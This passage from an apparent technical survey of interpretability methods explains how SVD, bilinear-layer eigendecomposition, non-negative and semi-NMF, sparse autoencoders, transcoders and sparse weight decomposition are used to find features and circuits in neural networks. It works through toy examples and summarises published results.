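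Composition scores are the same for every prompt, whereas a head may use different components on different inputs. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead decomposed the score that a head gives to one pair of tokens:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ (xᵢ·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·xⱼ).

The researchers included the biases by appending a constant 1 to each residual stream vector. To separate signal from noise, they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. For example, if the terms are 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1, so the signal is 10 and 6. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually had at most 20 of the 64 possible terms, and often only two or three.

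The number of components each head used fitted what the head does, so this number can be a clue to the kind of operation a head performs. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one component. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense because checking whether two tokens are identical means comparing them in every respect.

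Franco and Crovella trace a circuit starting from a mover head that places more than half its attention on one token. They project the output of every earlier head onto the signal directions, keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution, and repeat from those heads. They did this for 256 prompts and kept only the most frequent connections in the resulting graph. Of the heads in the filtered graph, 52% belonged to the published circuit, and the graph included 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the extra heads may be mistakes, but others could be real parts that the earlier study missed, since the published circuit is incomplete.

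Franco and Crovella's interventions supported most of the connections they tested. Subtracting the signal from the stream generally made the model worse at the task, and adding more of it made the model better. These edits typically changed the length of the stream vector by less than 1%. Franco and Crovella compared them with edits along randomly chosen singular vectors outside the signal. However, they traced only attention heads, and they say their noise rule may be too permissive.

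A short list of signal terms is also weak evidence by itself. If 64 terms had random signs, most would cancel, and removing a few of the largest could bring the sum below zero. As a control, Franco and colleagues later randomly rotated the singular vectors of heads in Pythia-160M while keeping the singular values. They measured sparsity as the square of the terms' average size divided by the average of their squares, which is 1 if all terms have equal size and 1/64 if only one of 64 is non-zero. This ratio fell during training with the true singular vectors, but not with the rotated ones. One to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for the attention of the heads they examined.

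### Why singular vectors sometimes match features

Franco and colleagues use a toy model to explain why SVD might recover something useful in an attention head, even though it failed to recover a and b. The model learns its features and the weights of one head together. One part of the loss trains the model to reconstruct its features from a compressed vector, and the other trains the head to attend to tokens that contain certain pairs of features.

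When the head had to recognise 20 feature pairs, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, each feature in those pairs came to match a singular vector. The strongest pair generally aligned first. The other features then shifted until they were perpendicular to it, which reduced interference. Training had already made the important features nearly perpendicular, so SVD did not have to force perpendicular directions onto overlapping features.

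Real models may not meet this condition. When the head had more feature pairs to recognise than dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, although most vectors still aligned with features. Franco and colleagues also froze the features in unevenly spread arrangements, covering the range of unevenness they had estimated for GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even when the arrangement was very uneven, which is a good but inexact match (a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees). They did not make this comparison in a real model, where the true features are unknown.

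### Singular directions as parts of circuits

If one head can perform several unrelated functions, a circuit diagram with whole heads as its nodes is too coarse. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) used singular directions as the nodes instead. According to Franco and colleagues, it found that a single head can carry out several independent computations, which a researcher can switch on or off along individual directions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) divides the stream further by projecting the output of each earlier component onto each singular vector of a later head's QK matrix. Each pair of a source and a direction is then a candidate signal that can be removed separately.

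There is also some evidence that singular vectors recur across heads. Franco and colleagues cite earlier work that found nearly identical ones in several heads and called them control signals.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) extends the approach to layers of neurons. It divides the weights into "detector-effector units", each with a singular vector that detects an input pattern and a linked vector that affects the output. The paper reports that, on the GPT-2 family, this method finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that have to train a dictionary. However, SVD doesn't remove the non-linear step between a neuron layer's two matrices. A ReLU acts on individual neurons, so two singular components that are perpendicular before the ReLU can affect each other after it.

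Many of these methods require choosing a few components to keep. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the singular values of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for random matrices. It found clear departures from this range among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. Where these departures occurred, the singular vectors also overlapped considerably with the main directions of the activations. As the results for inhibition heads also indicated, discarding the weakest components can remove something the network has learned.

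### Bilinear layers: a network built to be decomposed

A different way to deal with the non-linear step is to change the layer. Many current transformers use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a non-linear function. A bilinear layer omits that function and only multiplies:

neuron k = (gₖ·x)(hₖ·x) = xᵀ(gₖhₖᵀ)x.

The layer is still non-linear in x, but its weights now describe it completely. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, collect these matrices into a third-order tensor, an array with three indices, one for the output and two for a pair of inputs. Choosing an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, gives a weighted sum of the matrices. Call this sum Q. Both sides of Q are multiplied by the same x, so replacing Q with the average of Q and Qᵀ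 doesn't change the output. The resulting matrix is symmetric, and every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. The output is therefore

xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + ….

This decomposition is exact and contains no products of different eigenvectors. Without an output direction, one can merge the two input indices into one, apply SVD to the resulting matrix, and then find the eigenvectors for each component.

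A neuron that computes (a·x)(b·x) has a large output only if both patterns are present. Its symmetric matrix is ½(abᵀ + baᵀ), with eigenvectors (1,1,1,1)/2 and (1,1,−1,−1)/2 and eigenvalues 1 and −1. The eigenvectors are again proportional to a+b and a−b, even though the neuron multiplies a·x by b·x. The decomposition reproduces the neuron's output, since ¼[(s+t)² − (s−t)²] = st, where s = a·x and t = b·x, but the eigenvectors must be added and subtracted to recognise the two patterns.

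### Results in image and language models

Pearce and colleagues first trained small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors looked like the whole digit or strokes of it, and only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors also recurred across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on the size of the model. Separate runs share pixel coordinates but not internal coordinates, and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found that the leading weight subspaces of small networks trained from different seeds overlapped no more than random subspaces.

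In one experiment with a known answer, a network learned to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was that picture. One eigenvector was enough because its dot product with the image is squared, so the picture and its negative both give a large positive value. Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to construct patterns that made the network misclassify images when added to them. This shows that the eigenvectors affect the output as well as looking sensible.

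For language, they trained a six-layer bilinear transformer on simple stories and extracted features with sparse autoencoders. One output feature was active on words such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words such as "good". Its strongest inputs were negation features paired with negative-sentiment features, and neither kind was enough alone. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, which is almost exactly the pattern of the product (a·x)(b·x), with negation and negative sentiment in place of a and b. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active.

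Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. A broader test covered many features in three models with 6, 12 and 16 layers. When the feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and most features exceeded 0.75 with two. These results suggest that low-rank structure is common, at least when a feature is strongly active. But the output features came from sparse autoencoders trained on data, so the language results depend on that data as well as the weights.

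The main limitation is that the method applies exactly only to models with bilinear layers, not to ReLU networks or the gated layers in most current models. In experiments by Pearce and colleagues, bilinear layers reached the same loss for equal training time and a marginally worse loss for equal data, so they seem to reduce performance only slightly. The larger obstacle is that developers would have to adopt bilinear layers before training, and an explanation of a bilinear model does not necessarily apply to a model with a different architecture.

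### When to use these methods

SVD works best on linear maps that perform few functions, so the OV and QK matrices of attention heads are good candidates. Because it takes little compute and has few settings to tune, it is also a sensible baseline for methods that require training. Eigenvectors are the natural choice for bilinear layers, where they describe an output exactly. Neither method is a good way to list all the features in a wide layer that uses superposition.

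Several signs suggest that a component has mixed mechanisms together:

- Its singular value is close to a neighbour's, and its direction changes noticeably after a small change to the weights.
- It has positive weights on one recognisable pattern and negative weights on another, while a second component of the same matrix contains their sum. In W this is how a−b and a+b give away a and b.
- In a bilinear layer, two large eigenvalues have similar sizes and opposite signs, which suggests a product of two features.
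- Removing the component damages behaviours that have no apparent connection. This can also mean that a genuine component is shared, so the next step is to look for a rotation within the leading components that separates the behaviours.

Choosing such a rotation requires a constraint that suits the network, for example non-negativity for ReLU activations.

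## Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a matrix with no negative entries by a product UVᵀ, where U and V also have none. The researcher chooses the number of components, r, and an algorithm looks for the U and V with the smallest squared error. Components can only be added, so none can cancel part of another the way a−b does in the SVD of the example matrix. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, credit Lee and Seung (1999) with showing that this constraint encourages components to be recognisable parts, such as the eyes and noses in pictures of faces.

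### The multiplicative update rule

The classic algorithm fills U and V with random positive numbers and then alternates between two updates:

U ← U ∘ (WV) / (UVᵀV)

V ← V ∘ (WᵀU) / (VUᵀU)

Here ∘ and the division work entry by entry. If UVᵀ already equals W, both fractions are 1 and nothing changes. If the approximation is too small at the inputs a component uses, the fraction exceeds 1 and the entry grows. Entries stay non-negative because they are only ever multiplied by non-negative numbers. The squared error never rises, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so the result depends on the starting values.

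For the example matrix W, with rows a, b and a+b, we can start with the read directions (2,2,1,1) and (1,1,2,2) and set every entry of U to 1. The first update changes neuron 1's entries in U from (1, 1) to (2/9, 1/9), so the neuron now relies mainly on the first component. The second update changes that component's read direction to about (2.2, 2.2, 0.9, 0.9). After another round, neuron 1 uses the first component 4.3 times as much as the second, and the larger entries in the first component's read direction are 3.4 times the smaller ones. Further rounds shrink the smaller numbers towards zero, which leaves a and b.

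### Why NMF recovers a and b

This pair of components is unique up to order and scale. W has rank two, so both read directions must be combinations of a and b. Neither combination can include a negative multiple of a or b, because a and b have no input in common and the multiple would put a negative number into V. Neuron 1's weights are a alone, and components can only add, so every component that contributes to neuron 1 must be free of b. One read direction is therefore a multiple of a. By the same argument for neuron 2, the other is a multiple of b.

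Both constraints are necessary. Banning negative numbers in V stops the read directions from moving apart, for example to 2a−b and 2b−a. Banning them in U stops the directions from moving together, for example to 2a+b and a+2b, because neuron 1 would then have to subtract one component from the other. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) describes the general case similarly.

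The argument also requires that some neurons use only one pattern and some inputs belong to only one. The matrix with rows (2,2,1,1), (1,1,2,2) and (3,3,3,3) has two quite different exact factorisations. One uses a and b as its patterns, and every neuron mixes them. The other uses the first two rows of the matrix as its patterns, so every input belongs to both.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls a factor separable if every component has at least one row where it is the only non-zero entry, a condition it credits to Donoho and Stodden. Both factors of W are separable, but according to the paper most data sets don't meet this condition. A weaker condition, described in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, is that the rows of each factor are "sufficiently scattered". Roughly, the rows must spread towards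 every edge of the non-negative region but don't have to reach its corners. If both factors meet this condition and r equals the rank of the matrix, an exact factorisation is unique up to the order and scale of the components. Trained networks give only approximate factorisations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness for them, but it is still worth checking whether the factors contain neurons and inputs that use almost only one component.

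### Choosing the number of components

One way to choose r is to plot the reconstruction error against it and look for the point after which extra components barely reduce the error. For W, the squared error is 8 with no components, 2 with one and 0 with two. In a trained network the curve often has no clear bend. Adding a component to NMF can change the existing ones. With r = 1 the read direction for W is (1,1,1,1), but with r = 2, a and b replace it. SVD keeps its first component and adds a second.

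A researcher can also choose r by stability, running NMF from several random starts, matching components across runs by cosine similarity, and keeping an r for which the same components return. This can reveal that r is too large even when the error doesn't. With three components, W can again be factorised with zero error, but the solutions include both {a, b, a+b} and {b, (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0)}, so restarts can disagree. Stability doesn't show that the non-negativity constraint suits the network, though.

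### Matrices with negative entries

Trained weights include negative values, so NMF needs some adjustment. Suppose a neuron receives input from a left and a right position in an image, through four channels at each. Channels 1 and 2 respond to fine texture, and channels 3 and 4 to coarse texture. If the neuron detects fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right, its weights might be (1,1,−1,−1) on the left and (−1,−1,1,1) on the right. With a = (1,1,0,0) and b = (0,0,1,1), these are a−b and b−a.

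One option is to split the matrix into an excitatory part, with the positive weights, and an inhibitory part, with the absolute values of the negative weights. Here the excitatory part has rows a and b, and the inhibitory part has rows b and a. Stacking the two parts and applying NMF gives a and b as read directions. Subtracting each component's inhibitory entries from its excitatory ones then gives its spatial pattern. Component a excites on the left and inhibits on the right, and b does the opposite.

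One-sided NMF requires only one factor to be non-negative. If that factor contains the read directions, a and b still work, but so do (2,2,1,1) and (1,1,2,2), whose difference is also a−b. Dropping the other constraint allows the read directions to become more similar. Semi-NMF is the same model under another name. Researchers usually apply it to activations, with signed features and non-negative coefficients, which allows the features to become less similar. Both uses often need a further constraint, such as sparsity, to determine a single solution.

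### High-low frequency detectors

The best-known use of NMF on a network's weights is in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), published when mechanistic interpretability still mostly meant studying image classifiers. The paper examined 15 neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, all in mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1. The researchers established what the neurons respond to by synthesising images that activated them strongly, collecting real images that did the same, and measuring their responses to artificial patterns at different angles. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

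The neurons could have become oriented by combining earlier detectors that were already oriented, or by arranging unoriented detectors of fine and coarse texture in space. The weights supported the second explanation. Most of the strong weights into each oriented neuron came from two groups of earlier neurons, and the two groups' weights had opposite spatial patterns. The groups contained the same earlier neurons for every oriented neuron.

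To check these groups, the researchers applied one-sided NMF to the connections between six of the detectors and each of the two preceding layers. They required the factor over channels to be positive but allowed the factor over positions to have either sign. They obtained a high-frequency (HF) factor and a low-frequency (LF) factor, each a weighted group of earlier neurons:

| Preceding layer | Factor | Five largest loadings |
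|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | HF | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| conv2d2 | LF | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | HF | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| conv2d1 | LF | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

The loadings fall slowly, especially in the LF factors, so no single earlier neuron could represent a factor. The scale of a factor is arbitrary, so the larger numbers in the HF factors don't mean that fine texture matters more.

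The spatial factors showed that wherever the HF factor excited a detector, the LF factor inhibited it, and vice versa. This arrangement rotated with the detector's orientation. The researchers also presented single-frequency patterns at many angles. The factors' responses depended on the frequency but varied little with the angle, which is good evidence that the HF and LF labels are correct.

The evidence that there are exactly two parts is weaker. The spatial patterns were close to mirror images, so a method that allowed signed channel factors could describe much of the same structure with one component, "high minus low". The network's design may also have contributed to the result. A narrow layer sits between conv2d2 and mixed3a, so the researchers had to factorise expanded weights, which were already a product of smaller matrices. However, they found similar factors in other networks without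 this bottleneck. One input neuron didn't fit the two-part account neatly. It detects contrasts in texture, and so already has a spatial structure, but it contributed as if it simply detected fine texture.

### Weight banding

*Visualizing Weights* recommends using non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce a neuron's input channels to three factors, then displaying them as red, green and blue, which turns the weights into a small colour picture. Throughout the last convolutional layer of several image classifiers, these pictures consisted of horizontal stripes. Ludwig Schubert came across the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) investigated them in *Weight Banding*.

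Petrov and colleagues found horizontal stripes in the weights of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, which average each channel over all positions before classifying the image, but not in AlexNet, which lacks this averaging step. The stripes mean that the weights depend on vertical position and barely on horizontal position. Petrov and colleagues suggested that networks learn them to preserve information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise destroy.

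They tested this by training a simplified network. When they rotated the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, which ruled out a numerical fault and showed that the orientation came from the data. When they removed the final averaging, the stripes disappeared, although the new network had 49 times as many parameters in its last layer and overfitted. Averaging only along each row removed the stripes from the last layer, but surprisingly they remained in the one before. Both main results held when they retrained the three standard networks, except that VGG19 kept its stripes without the averaging.

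Here NMF displayed the weights, and the evidence for a cause came from retraining. The bands also recur differently from the HF and LF factors, in that many neurons share a spatial layout regardless of what their input channels represent.

### Three problems with weight factors

*Visualizing Weights* lists three drawbacks of replacing neurons with factors. The first is that one factor can combine neurons that respond to opposite images. For example, boundary detectors give similar weights to high-low frequency detectors facing either way, so a factor can contain both kinds with little increase in reconstruction error. Per-example gradients can separate them.

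Factors group neurons together, but a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a group's total input doesn't determine its total output. Two neurons with inputs of 3 and −3 have a total input of 0 and a total output of 3, whereas two neurons with inputs of 0 have the same total input but a total output of 0.

Third, factorising each neuron separately gives each one its own set of factors, which makes it hard to understand the whole network without converting the factors back into neurons. Even for their colour pictures, Petrov and colleagues needed a rule of thumb to match the factors of different neurons. Factorising a family of neurons together, as the frequency study did, solves the problem within that family.

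### NMF of image activations

ReLU activations are never negative, so NMF can be applied to them directly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied it to the activations of InceptionV1 on a single image. A layer's activations have two spatial dimensions and a channel dimension. Flattening the spatial dimensions gives a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Each component is a group of channels and a map of where in the image the group is active.

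According to the article, such groups represent the activations less efficiently than groups found without the constraint, but seem more independent and more meaningful. The judgement that they seem more independent and meaningful was based on experience rather than measurement. The article also proposes factorising gradients to find what would change the output, or attributions (estimates of how much each activation contributed) to find what produced it.

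The researchers computed new groups for every image and warned that reusing them on another image wouldn't work well. A component could therefore recur across positions in one image, but the method didn't identify components that recur across inputs. Factorising the activations for many inputs together can identify them, because all the inputs then share one set of components.

### Semi-NMF in language models

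Ecco, a software tool for examining language models, applied NMF to the neurons of transformers. Its documentation gives a default of ten components. But neurons in language models often have negative activations, which ordinary NMF can't represent. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on network activations has therefore largely used semi-NMF.

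Shafran and colleagues applied it to the neuron layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. They arranged the activations in a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it by ZY. Each column of Z is a feature, which is a signed combination of neurons. Y is non-negative and records how strongly each token uses each feature, so it also shows which pieces of text to read when labelling a feature. The updates are

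Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Y ← Y ∘ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The first is a least-squares fit, with a small λ to keep the calculation stable. In the second, [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. If nothing is negative, the fraction is the same as in ordinary NMF. At each step, Shafran and colleagues also keep only the largest 1% of the entries in each column of Z (5% in GPT-2 small) and set the rest to zero, so that each feature uses few neurons. Multiplying a feature by the layer's output weights gives the direction it writes to the residual stream.

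They trained on only 200 generated sentences covering 20 chosen concepts, with 100 to 400 features. To test a feature, a language model described it and wrote new sentences that did or didn't fit the description. More than 75% of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the others. Publicly available sparse autoencoders, trained on the outputs of the neuron layers, did about as well or slightly worse. Scores generally rose with more features but fell in one layer of Gemma, perhaps because there were more features than concepts to find.

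Shafran and colleagues then amplified individual features while the model continued the words "I think that". Another language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF features scored higher than sparse autoencoder features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat directions calculated from labelled examples by subtracting the average activation without a concept from the average with it. Absolute scores were modest. In Llama, the harmonic mean of the two ratings averaged 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45, even though the evaluation used each feature's best combination of strength and sign.

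The comparison doesn't show that semi-NMF would replace sparse autoencoders at full scale. To compare the methods under similar conditions, Shafran and colleagues trained autoencoders with 100 features on the same small data set, but they report that this made training unstable and that many features stopped activating. They didn't try more than 500 semi-NMF features. In their survey, Barez and colleagues, who include Shafran and Geva, also describe semi-NMF as competitive in small evaluations and say that large-scale comparisons remain limited.

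The starting point had little effect on quality. Random, SVD-based and clustering-based starts gave similar average scores in Llama, but took about 3,300, 2,500 and 1,500 iterations respectively. This comparison is a weaker test of stability than the one described above, because different sets of features can have the same average score.

On sentences about time, the features for the seven weekdays shared a core of neurons, and each feature also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 large raised the scores of all seven weekday names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of almost all the other days.

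To look for more such cases, Shafran and colleagues factorised the feature matrix again with fewer components, which grouped specific features under broader ones. In Llama, a broad feature promoted 46% of the words its specific features promoted, compared with 5% for randomly matched features. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. The test sentences came from lists of things and their parts, so the figures don't show how common such groupings are in ordinary text.

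## Sparse dictionaries with more components than dimensions

Under superposition, a full list of features needs more directions than the layer has dimensions. SVD cannot return that many, and researchers usually run NMF with far fewer. The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Let T be the matrix with these three rows. Then TᵀT is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so both singular values are √1.5 ≈ 1.22 and SVD again has no preferred axes. Making one feature more common than the others would make the singular values unequal, but SVD's perpendicular directions could still match at most one of the three features. Ordinary NMF doesn't apply because T has negative entries. Semi-NMF with two components also fails, because non-negative combinations of two directions cover less than half the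 plane.

A dictionary containing all three directions describes each row of T with one non-zero coefficient, but with the third direction included, the coefficients are no longer unique. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number t to all three coefficients gives the same vector. For example, d₁ has the coefficients (1, 0, 0) but also (1+t, t, t). We need another constraint to choose between them, usually sparsity, which means using as few directions as possible for each vector.

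### Sparse autoencoders

The most common way to learn a sparse dictionary from activations is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer. For an activation vector x, it computes

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·x + cⱼ) and x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ + b.

The encoder directions e₁, …, eₘ determine how active each feature is, and the decoder directions d₁, …, dₘ rebuild the vector. Ignoring the constant b, this gives X ≈ FD for a matrix X whose rows are activation vectors, where F has one row of feature values per input and D has one row per decoder direction. Like semi-NMF, this factorisation has non-negative coefficients, but m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. The entries of F are also more constrained than in semi-NMF, because the encoder has to calculate them from x in a single step.

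Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity. Without the factor ‖dⱼ‖, training could reduce the penalty by halving every fⱼ and doubling the length of every dⱼ, which would not make anything sparser.

For the three directions above, we can set each eⱼ equal to dⱼ and leave out the constants. The input d₁ then produces the sums 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. But if features 1 and 2 are active together, the sums are ½, ½ and −1, and the reconstruction is half the correct length. If all three are active equally, they cancel to zero, and no method could detect them from the activations.

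Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that mutual exclusion may matter more to superposition than sparsity itself. They trained a toy network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. The network represented each group in its own five-dimensional subspace, so feature directions overlapped within a group but were perpendicular between groups.

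The penalty makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how active features are. For example, if one feature with a direction of length one has the true value 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. Some versions avoid this by removing the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature values for each input (TopK), or an average of k per input across a batch (BatchTopK). Others use a penalty that levels off as feature values grow. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses one based on tanh(4fⱼ‖dⱼ‖), which adds nearly the same amount to the loss for each clearly active feature, however large its value.

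### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore factorises the matrix of outputs, using coefficients calculated from the inputs. Each feature adds ReLU(eⱼ·x + cⱼ)dⱼ to the prediction, which is a weight component with read direction eⱼ, write direction dⱼ and a ReLU between them.

Transcoders are convenient for tracing circuits because they replace a whole neuron layer with features that each have one read direction and one write direction. With an autoencoder on each side of the layer, a researcher still has to work out how the features on one side affect those on the other through the layer's non-linear step.

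An ordinary neuron also has one read direction and one write direction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning they closely match single neurons of the original layer. For those features, the dictionary adds little to what the original weights contain.

### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Researchers choose both the number of features and how many may be active at once, and these choices vary widely. One of the transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* has 262,144 features, with 32 active on each token. The autoencoders in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also average 32 active features, and the researchers trained them on 500 million tokens.

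Reconstruction error usually falls as the dictionary grows or as more components are active at once, so it can't identify a correct value for either number. It is more informative to insert the reconstruction into the network and measure how much the network's loss increases. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) plots this increase against the average number of active parts, and its learned weight components did better than transcoders on this comparison. But this test can't distinguish between dictionaries that preserve the network's behaviour equally well.

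In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. Suppose a layer represents sweet recipes as (1, 0.3) and savoury recipes as (1, −0.3). A dictionary with one feature will use (1, 0), a general recipe feature, with a squared error of 0.09 on each input. A dictionary with two features can use the directions of the two vectors themselves and have no error. A larger dictionary could also reach zero error by keeping the general feature and adding (0, 1) for sweet and (0, −1) for savoury, but two features would then be active on each recipe, and the penalty would be 1.3λ instead of 1.04λ. Training therefore favours the two narrow features, and the general one disappears.

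This is a serious problem when looking for recurring components, because the two kinds of recipe share a component in the small dictionary but none in the larger one, although the network hasn't changed. If a later layer uses only the first coordinate, the small dictionary describes the computation better, despite its larger error. Dictionaries also differ between training runs, even at a fixed size.

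One remedy is to recover the broad features afterwards by factorising the learned features a second time, as Shafran and colleagues did with their semi-NMF features. Another is the Matryoshka objective, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses for one experiment. It requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, which favours keeping some broad features.

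### Virtual weights between features

With a dictionary for each layer, we can describe the weights as connections between features instead of neurons. If an earlier feature writes dᵢ to the residual stream and a later one reads eⱼ, each unit of the first feature's activity adds eⱼ·dᵢ, called the virtual weight, to the second feature's input. Huang and Hahn point out that circuits made of sparse features are normally specific to one input, because different inputs activate different features. Virtual weights are the same for every input, so in principle they could describe the whole network at once.

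The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features. Suppose three earlier features write the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, three later features read the same directions, and each later feature should respond only to its own counterpart. The ideal matrix of virtual weights is the 3×3 identity matrix, but the actual matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. Training can't remove all the unwanted entries, because the signals pass through only two dimensions, which limits the matrix to rank two, and the identity matrix has rank three. In general, passing m separate signals through d dimensions leaves a total squared error of at least m − d.

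The unwanted entries are interference weights. If features 1 and 2 never occur together, the −½ between them has no effect, because the ReLU removes it. If they do occur together, the −½ halves both signals. A list of virtual weights doesn't show whether two features occur together.

### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a trained network. They define these as connections that run through the residual stream between interpretable parts and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their one-layer transformer has four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They left out normalisation so that every path would be a fixed product of matrices, and trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace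 the neurons.

They then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those that pass through attention. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The expanded model exactly reproduces the original when the transcoder's error is added back.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these weights. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions. For a virtual weight w that raises or lowers the score of one token, it is

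½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the model has already ruled the token out whenever the source is active. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

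For example, the model can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". On the direct path from input token to output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place, behind "T", which is a more common continuation. This path does not use the transcoder, so a faulty dictionary cannot explain the result.

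Large weights can be helpful or misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. Position had little net effect on another feature, which was active on newlines in code, even though its largest positive weights came from token positions. Position also reached this feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled.

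Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Effectiveness separated them better, though only at the top: the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. (The model's loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the tokens.)

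However, the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When only 1% remained, roughly the original model's parameter count, performance was much worse. A random sample suggested that 47.6% of all virtual weights help at least slightly. By another estimate, 2.4% of all virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but Turner and colleagues could not test this directly because measuring every weight's helpfulness takes too much computation.

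They conclude that removing interference isn't enough to make this model simple, and suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong components. The same computation might need far fewer connections if, for example, the components grouped tokens by language or part of speech. Their transcoder also contained several polysemantic features, so a better dictionary might help. The study covers only one very small model, but similar interference should occur wherever many features pass through few dimensions.

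### Factorising weights into sparse factors

Transcoders limit how many features are active on an input, but each feature may connect to every dimension. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, limit the connections instead. Their method, SWD, approximates a weight matrix by UVᵀ, where most entries of U and V are zero. Each component reads from a limited set of input dimensions and writes to a limited set of output dimensions, but every component is used on every input. Like SVD, SWD returns at most as many components as the matrix's smaller dimension.

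Sparse factors help with the rotation problem. The example matrix with rows a, b and a+b can be factorised exactly into a and b with 8 non-zero entries across the two factors, whereas using a+b and a−b requires 13. A method that looks for the two-component factorisation with the fewest non-zero entries therefore finds a and b, without forbidding negative numbers as NMF does.

For a trained network, SWD minimises

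average of ‖(W − UVᵀ)x‖², with at most K non-zero entries in U and V together.

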